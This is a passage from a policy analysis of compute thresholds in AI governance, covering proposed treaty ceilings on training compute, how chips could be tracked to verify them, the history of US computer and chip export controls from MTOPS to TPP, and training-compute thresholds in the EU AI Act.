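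NATO has partly compensated for these weaknesses. Members also agreed in 2014 to spend at least a fifth of their defence budgets on major equipment, and NATO gives each member separate targets for the forces it should provide. The 2% target stayed the same for 11 years and helped finance ministries and arms manufacturers to plan. Russia's invasions of Ukraine probably did more than the target to raise spending, and the target was never meant to create stability between rivals. An AI model's capability depends on how well its developer uses training compute, much as fighting power depends on how well a country uses its defence budget.

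### Proposed ceilings on AI training

Most proposed AI treaties aim to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, until somebody can show how to build it safely. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty that would prohibit AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that advocates a halt to superintelligence research, wrote a longer draft with detailed provisions on chips. *How to not build AGI*, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits on both the total compute used for a model and the speed at which it runs. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, would route frontier development through a single international body. *Toward a Global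 Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to make a limit enforceable.

| Proposal | Ceiling on training compute | Lower level for licences, monitoring or reports | Limits on speed or clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No number |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities |
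| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No number | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licences from 10^17 |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, reports from 10^18 |

The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from *How to Catch a GPU*. That paper also lists the 10^25 figure as a ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues describe that figure as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

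An H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip that runs at 989 trillion FLOP/s at the precision Scher and colleagues use for their definition. A cluster of 16 therefore runs at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 100,000 such chips. The strictest ceiling on training compute is a thousandth of the loosest, whereas the largest and smallest tonnage limits of 1922, which applied to different countries, differed by a factor of three.

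Scher and colleagues point out that numerical caps are common in treaties, giving the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests as an example, and argue that they prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer language. That limit did prevent disputes about wording, but it did not prevent years of argument about whether particular tests had exceeded it. Training compute should be easier to establish than the yield of an underground explosion, provided that inspectors have access to the chips. Without that access, rivals will have to estimate it from outside, as they did with test yields.

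### Reasons for the values

Most proposers would prefer to limit what models can do, but tests come only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then also have to control the model's use, which would require more intrusive measures.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains how the group chose its numbers. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast how a model's prediction error will fall as compute grows, but these laws assume fixed algorithms and data, and prediction error is a poor guide to whether a model could, for example, carry out AI research by itself. Given this uncertainty, MIRI set its limit below the frontier, at 10^24 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of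 late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. MIRI accepts that the choice is "a gamble" that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts.

The draft sets its other values for more practical reasons. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them, so no treaty could recall those weights. The draft limits further training to 10^23 FLOP to keep people from making these models much more capable. Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because models of that size have so far seemed harmless and a hobbyist would be unlikely to reach that level by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend.

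Miotti presents the two numbers in his draft as starting points and calls them imperfect proxies. Aguirre set his limit at 10^27 FLOP, more than any training run had used when he wrote, so that it would stop further growth without prohibiting existing models. He calls a compute limit a blunt tool and expects it to prevent runaway superintelligence, but not every dangerous system below that level. For those systems, he relies on legal liability and safety regulation.

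Aguirre also counts computation more broadly. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, he counts all the computation on which a model's output depends, including data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the large model's training counts too. His limit on speed applies to inference, while Scher and colleagues largely leave the use of existing models alone. The public would lose less under their treaty, but companies could still compete through inference, much as the navies competed in cruisers after 1922.

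### Checking compliance

Computing is harder to detect than a battleship, so the proposals rely on counting and monitoring chips. This is easier because chip production is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and one company in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record new chips before anyone used them.

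Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Each country would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit its code and data and wait for written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could request a short-notice inspection of a suspected hidden site, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve the request.

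This resembles the declarations, notifications and inspections of New START, but the objects are smaller and far more numerous. New START covered at most 800 launchers and bombers on each side. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but on the order of a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

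Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that are unusual for a building of its size. The rooftop equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and a facility with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100s if the owner does not try to hide them, but a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if the owner does. The estimate of 10,000 rests mainly on one public study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

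The size of the ceiling determines how much this matters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, used efficiently, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters, assuming the same speed per chip.

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
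| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months |

A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety but is much harder to verify. A hidden facility with 1,000 chips could break the lower limit in under two weeks, while breaking the higher one in a reasonable time would take a facility too large to hide easily. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips, and says it gave ease of monitoring little weight. Earlier negotiators sometimes made the opposite choice. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water left out underground tests because governments could not reliably detect them.

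Chips could also be built to help monitor and control their own use. Aguirre wants each large cluster to need regular permission from a remote authority, using security features like those that let Apple lock a stolen phone. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that treaties would depend most on the least mature ones. An H100 already has counters that record its operations, but NVIDIA designed them to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the chip's internal software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to put into use in sufficient numbers. Until then, inspectors would have to visit the chips. Ansari argues that no chip will withstand every attempt by a state to break into it, so the hardware need only reveal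 tampering, as seals do at nuclear plants.

Detection is also of little use if it comes too late for a response. A country that openly broke the Washington treaty needed years to build a battleship, and its rivals could use that time to build their own. A country that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 FLOP the same day. Training a dangerous model might take much longer, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in existence could make the warning time too short. Destroying the chips would lengthen it, perhaps to a decade or more, because the country would first have to rebuild its supply. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI, but would gather them in fewer places, where other countries could disable them more easily. That might deter a violation, but it would also give a country that feared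 an attack a reason to hide some of its chips.

### A ceiling that would have to fall

The main objection to a fixed compute ceiling is that it becomes less safe over time. MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and suspects that the recent rate is higher. At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then reach it without crossing the monitoring threshold. The smallest cluster that inspectors need to find would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years.

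The nuclear limits had less of this problem. Weapons became more accurate, but 150 kilotons remained the same amount of explosive energy, and a warhead counted under New START in 2026 was about as destructive as one counted in 2011. The published AI ceilings have already lost some of their original meaning. Miotti proposed 10^24 FLOP in 2023, Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still gave it in May 2026. At MIRI's rate, a model trained up to that limit in 2025 would match one trained with nine times as much compute in 2023.

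Thresholds for oversight, unlike treaty ceilings, may need to rise over time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 FLOP as a standard for extra scrutiny that should increase so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Governments that copied a number from such a rule into a treaty ceiling would also have to lower it over time instead of raising it.

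The proposers know about this problem and address it differently. Miotti's draft provides for a review at least once a year and states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit. He admits that a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long" if the compute needed for the most capable systems falls as fast as it did for image recognition, by a factor of 2.5 each year, but he thinks even a temporary limit would provide valuable time.

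To judge how far to lower the limit, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel give models a broad set of tests. If a model matched an earlier leader's score with a third of the compute, the panel would have evidence for cutting the limit by about two-thirds. Errors in the tests would affect the size of the adjustment, but each developer could still calculate its limit before training. The researchers advise a substantial safety margin because testing methods are immature.

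Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that aims to stop the improvement itself by banning research that makes general AI more capable. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, so inspectors who found an unknown method in one would have evidence of forbidden research. If the ban worked, the ceiling could stay the same for decades. They also argue that gradual progress is less worrying because it gives warning. A single invention can equal years of gradual progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

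The research ban makes the fixed number easier to defend, but the hardest thing to verify would no longer be something inspectors can count. Inspectors can compare a list of chips with the chips in a building, whereas governments enforcing the ban would have to use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to find out what thousands or tens of thousands of researchers were working on. Researchers can develop new ideas without a large facility, and people can disagree about which research counts as a step towards superintelligence.

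The voting rules could also keep the ceiling too high. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would last only 30 days unless the executive council approved it. At first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Suppose Chinese researchers found a method that cut the necessary compute tenfold. The safe response would be to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, but China would have an incentive to block the change or deny that the method worked. The veto may be necessary to persuade both countries to join, but it also means that the ceiling would stay the same whenever they disagreed, even if training below it had become more dangerous.

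Raising or removing the ceiling would be just as contentious. New START had an end date, whereas the AI proposals would keep their limits until superintelligence became safe to build. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it is still unclear which conditions should lead governments to relax such limits. If the parties signed without agreeing on the conditions, the country that expected to gain most from resuming development would have reason to declare them met before the others did.

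## Performance limits in export controls on computers and chips

The United States can change its export limits alone, unlike the parties to a treaty, and it has done so many times over three decades. The Commerce Department requires licences to export computers and chips above a stated speed to certain countries, and it has revised the speed, the unit used to measure it and the list of countries. This history is mainly evidence about the stability of the number and about predictability for companies that make and sell hardware. It offers little evidence about stability between rivals, since China and Russia never agreed to the limits.

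### The MTOPS ceilings

Until 2006 the Commerce Department measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's design. The figure indicated raw speed, not how fast a machine would run a particular program, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress.

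US exporters needed a licence for computers above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992 and above 1,500 in 1994, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. In January 1996 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer without a licence, and Tier 2, which included South Korea and Poland, could buy machines up to 10,000 MTOPS. In Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4 countries, which the United States accused of supporting terrorism, could buy almost no computers.

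The Bureau of Export Administration explained in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, and that computers above 10,000 MTOPS had many strategic uses. It wanted limits that would work for the next 18 to 24 months. The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, which also applied to military buyers from October 2000.

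| Limit (MTOPS) | Rule published | Main reason officials gave | Time until the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | January 1996 | Such computers would soon be widely available | 3½ years |
| 12,300 | August 1999 | Expected machines with four and eight Pentium processors | 7 months |
| 20,000 | March 2000 | Advances in the computer industry | 7 months |
| 28,000 | October 2000 | An expected eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS | 3 months |
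| 85,000 | January 2001 | Rapid advances in computing | 14 months |
| 190,000 | March 2002 | Expected servers with 32 Itanium processors | 4 years |

Officials kept the 1996 limit almost twice as long as they had planned, then raised it in five steps over 31 months to 27 times its original level. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have required exporters to get licences to sell many ordinary office PCs to China.

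By raising the threshold, officials kept the controls on roughly the same kind of machine, one too fast for the mass market. But the controls' coverage of machines with important military uses shrank quickly. Designers of the Joint Strike Fighter, an American combat aircraft, had used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and a 2001 Energy Department report concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers.

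### GAO's objections

GAO reviewed the increases repeatedly and found the reasoning weak. Officials argued that computers below each new limit were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", but Johnson (2000) testified for GAO in *Export Controls* that no law or regulation defined either term. The law also required the president to report to Congress all military uses of the computers newly freed from controls. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report for the 28,000 limit covered 22 of 172 known uses.

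The 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on a wrong forecast. In December 2001 the Bush administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available within months, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found in May 2002 that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that officials had relied on information from the computer industry, which had asked for the change. The old limit placed little burden on exporters. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. Commerce replied to GAO that it had consulted other departments and allied governments and studied the market.

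The State Department conceded some gaps in the analysis, but argued that the government could no longer control fast computers because buyers could link slower ones into clusters. GAO had made much the same point in 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS and people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence. In 2002, however, GAO objected that the new limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. Both points can be true, because a cluster may match a supercomputer's raw speed but take much more work to run. The MTOPS limit was therefore a poor guide to how much computing a country could actually use.

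The increases also caused trouble with allies. The United States coordinates such limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that decides by consensus. When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without waiting for agreement, its partners were still at 28,000, so American companies could sell machines that their foreign competitors needed a licence to export. The other members accepted 190,000 that December. In 1993, Japan had protested when the United States alone raised a shared limit to 2,000 MTOPS, and Japan raised its own limit only to 1,500.

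### A new unit in 2006

In 1995, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, defenders of MTOPS argued that an imperfect but familiar measure gave policy "stability and continuity". On this view, the performance limit could rise as often as necessary, as long as exporters could keep using the same calculation.

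The government replaced it in April 2006 with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion FLOP/s. The new formula counted only operations on long, 64-bit numbers, which matter most in scientific work, and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. Vector processors apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and the government considered them more useful for military research. Take two computers that each peak at 2 teraflops:

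vector computer: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 WT

other computer: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 WT

With the limit at 0.75 WT, only the vector computer needed a licence. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

Even with the better unit, officials still had to decide where to put the limit. In GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), auditors reported that they could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over other values, because nobody had documented the steps. Since 2002, exporters had been able to sell 29 computers only under licences with extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them would no longer need a licence. The Commerce and Defense Departments defended their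 process as thorough.

The change also revealed an old mistake. One section of the regulations, on how to process certain licence applications, still used a figure of 500 MTOPS from the mid-1990s because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit.

### The chip limits of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, was at least 4,800, and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. NVIDIA's A100 just met both conditions, at 4,992 and 600 GB/s.

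A chip that fell short of either condition was exempt. Within about a month NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection cut to 400 GB/s and its computing speed unchanged. In March 2023 it added the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the same 400 GB/s connection. The H800's computing speed was more than three times the limit, but it needed no licence because its connection was slower. Economic theory predicts this bunching below a costly threshold, but here the manufacturer gave up very little of what the regulator cared about.

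The slower connection was a handicap because chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, but engineers could partly work around it. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

### Total processing performance

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed. The new rule relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is close to the earlier measure of speed:

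TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each one counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the formula includes a factor of 2. An exporter has to use the bit length that gives the highest result.

The H100's 989 trillion FLOP/s, its speed on 16-bit numbers, equal about 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second:

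2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP

On 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so the formula gives the same result. The formula does not count the doubled speed that NVIDIA advertises for data in which many values are zero.

The strictest controls applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. BIS also set a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop manufacturers from selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 fell under the same controls if its density was 5.92 or more. If a company split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main limit, but a density of 19.4, the same as the whole H100. Lighter controls began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density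 of at least 3.2.

| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,830 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### The H20 and the H200

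NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 was about 1% below the 2,400 threshold, and its density was below the 3.2 threshold. This time the company had to give up most of the chip's computing speed, so the H20 was far worse than the H800 for training. But the rule did not limit memory bandwidth, and NVIDIA gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers.

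In April 2025 the government closed this gap too, but without publishing a new limit. It told NVIDIA by letter that the H20, and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed, now needed a licence for export to China. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments. In July NVIDIA said the government had promised to grant licences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security went much further in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for China and Macau with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets certain conditions. The bureau names the NVIDIA H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the easier terms appear to depend on a 25% tariff that the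 United States collects when the chips pass through the country.

The new limit is just above the MI325X's TPP of about 20,900. Officials did the same in 2000, when they expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS and set the limit at 28,000. The January rule greatly changed the chance of getting a licence but kept the definition of a controlled chip, so the H200 still needs a licence because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

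### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It also controlled the export of model weights for the first time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the 2023 executive order. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to many foreign countries, even to its own servers.

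Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS took another 18 months to formally rescind the rule. Until then, the rule remained in place and companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about it, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

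The suspension also cast doubt on an older requirement. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in a country in "Country Group D:5", a list of arms-embargoed states that includes China. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations, so companies asked BIS whether the suspension covered it too, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS said it did not. That guidance came about a year after the suspension, and until then a company could have known its chips' TPP exactly without knowing whether it needed a licence.

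### The remote-access rule

The rule that replaced it took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed the 10^26 control on model weights. Its main new threshold concerns computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad instead of buying. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. In H100s, the threshold is

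12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

or about 95 standard servers with eight chips each. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about 13 months to perform 10^25 operations. NVIDIA's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of those would reach the same threshold.

The threshold applies to the combined access of all covered companies at one data centre. If a data centre rents 500 H100s to one Chinese company and 300 to another, the total is 12.7 million TPP and its suppliers need a licence. Separate sites count as one if they work as a single system. But if the two companies rented from unconnected data centres, each site would stay below the threshold. Using unconnected sites may not help much if a company wants to train one large model, but a company that only wants to answer users' questions can spread the work over many of them.

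WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low because the Diffusion Rule's licence exemption for small orders covered more than twice as much computing power. The comparison is loose, since the exemption limited how much one buyer could order in a year, while the new threshold limits how much certain companies can use at a data centre.

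A data centre can add up its TPP in minutes, but finding out who controls its customers is harder. A foreign takeover of one customer could put the data centre over the threshold even if no chips move. The rule treats such a change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation. If a data centre cannot or will not give an exporter enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Data centres that already supply a "significant" amount of computing power to covered companies have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not defined "significant", though it seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

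BIS also announced that, in its view, the 2023 licence requirement has always applied when a covered company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS says companies that broke the requirement should report themselves. An exporter that had read the requirement more narrowly could therefore learn in 2026 that it had been violating it for years. WilmerHale adds that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS's legal authority for parts of the new rule is unclear. A court could therefore remove the threshold before BIS has any reason to revise it.

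### Frequent revision or a steady rule

The MTOPS limits lasted between three months and four years, and the 2022 chip limits lasted about one year. The 4,800 TPP limit lasted longer, but mainly because officials adjusted the controls in other ways, through a letter about the H20 and a new licensing policy for the H200. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months without enforcement.

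The case for frequent revision is strongest where a fixed limit would clearly have failed. The 1996 limit would have come to cover office PCs if it had not been raised, and China could have kept buying H800s without the 2023 revision. But BIS could have avoided much of the H800 problem by requiring a licence for all chips above the processing speed limit, whatever their connection speed. Frequent revision also gives officials less time to check their reasons for each change, and GAO's reviews suggest that they often failed to do so.

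For manufacturers, the direction of a revision matters more than its frequency. When the government raised the MTOPS limits, companies could still sell every computer they had been allowed to sell before, and they gained new customers. They had little reason to complain about five increases in 31 months, and had lobbied for at least one of them. A tighter limit can make finished products unsaleable, as NVIDIA's $4.5 billion charge shows. It can also take effect before a new product has earned back its cost, since designing an advanced chip usually takes several years. NVIDIA responded quickly in 2022 because it could slow the connections on chips it had already designed, an option that a company with only one chip may not have.

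Advance notice would reduce these costs, but it would also weaken export controls, because buyers could stockpile before the deadline. In October 2023 BIS at first gave companies 30 days, then told NVIDIA within a week that the new limits applied to its main AI chips immediately. BIS issued the November 2026 rule only four days before it took effect. Surprise matters less for domestic laws that require AI developers to test their models or report incidents, because a developer gains little by rushing to finish a model if the duties will apply to it anyway. Regulators can therefore announce changes to the thresholds in these laws well ahead.

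## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Lawmakers use compute thresholds mainly to decide which AI developers have extra duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The threshold stayed the same until President Trump revoked the order 15 months later, in January 2025. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train.

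The cost test would have made SB 1047's threshold rise as computing became cheaper. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $150 million and the price of computing falls by a third each year. After two years the same run costs about $67 million, too little to bring the model under the law. A developer could then use 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP before its costs reached $100 million. A cost test can therefore act partly like a relative threshold, but developers have to forecast prices as well as operations.

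Later laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and South Korea (the AI Basic Act) also use compute thresholds. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the two American texts above. The European Commission has published detailed guidance on how to apply the EU threshold.

### Thresholds in the EU rules

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The Act itself sets only the first threshold in the table, and the others come from the Commission's guidelines. The Commission can amend the Act's threshold by delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

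| Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Reason given | Who can change it | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Such a model probably matches the most advanced ones | The Commission, by delegated act | No |
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | Typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | Raised from 10^22 before publication |
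| More than a third of the original model's compute, for a modified model | The company that modified the model becomes its provider | So much training should change the model significantly | The Commission, by revising its guidelines | No |
| About 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if the original's compute is unknown | As above | A third of 10^25 or 10^23 | Moves with those two thresholds | No |

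The 10^23 figure helps developers decide whether they have a general-purpose model at all. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which is hard for a small company to check. The European Commission started from a passage in the Act about models with at least a billion parameters. By the short formula for training compute, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens:

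10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

The draft guidelines set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, as the law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission explained that academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained several of its reference models below 10^23 only for research. After setting those models aside as unrepresentative, it raised the threshold tenfold to 10^23 FLOP within a few months, before any developer had duties under it.

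The 10^23 FLOP threshold is also only an indicator. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP to train it, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still count as general-purpose. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the guidelines do not bind developers. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a developer that ignores them takes a considerable risk.

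Under the one-third rule, the European Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the further training uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a sixth of the limit in this example. Developers that keep their training compute secret can therefore make the rule stricter for companies that build on their models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and says it wrote the rule mainly for future ones.

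### The EU procedure

The Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before they start a large run. A developer that knows its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission, even if the model does not exist yet. Suppose that on 1 March a developer commits its chips to a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, starting on 15 March and lasting 120 days. If that commitment makes it certain that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the developer has to notify the Commission by 15 March. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 FLOP after 30 days, and the extra duties apply from then on, with 90 days of training left.

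The developer can contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Safeguards generally don't help its case, because the Commission considers that a model still has its risks even when they are well controlled. The developer can add evidence after the notification, such as test results from after training ends. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end that day.

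The most advanced models improve every year, so the standard in this comparison rises while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might have been among the most advanced in 2023, but a developer that trained one in 2026 could have a good case for an exemption. The procedure can therefore make up for some of the threshold's aging, but only one model at a time. If 40 models were above the threshold and 25 of them had clearly fallen behind, the Commission could decide 25 separate cases or raise the threshold once. The Commission can also correct the opposite error by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

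To apply the threshold, the Commission also has to decide what counts as one model. It treats everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run (the main training run) as one model, whatever the products are called. The Commission chose this definition for legal certainty, since nobody has found a good way to tell a minor update from a new model. Outsiders may find it harder to apply, because they often don't know which products share a pre-training run.

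The definition also affects deadlines. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a company first sold a version of a model in June 2025, it could therefore release another version from the same training run under a new name in late 2026 and still have the later deadline. A competitor with a similar product from a newer run would already have to comply.

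*Article 51* requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art, taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but sets no timetable for doing so. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to catch only the leaders. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) notes that where an EU law doesn't specify timing, the Commission may decide when to adopt such measures.

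### Which operations count

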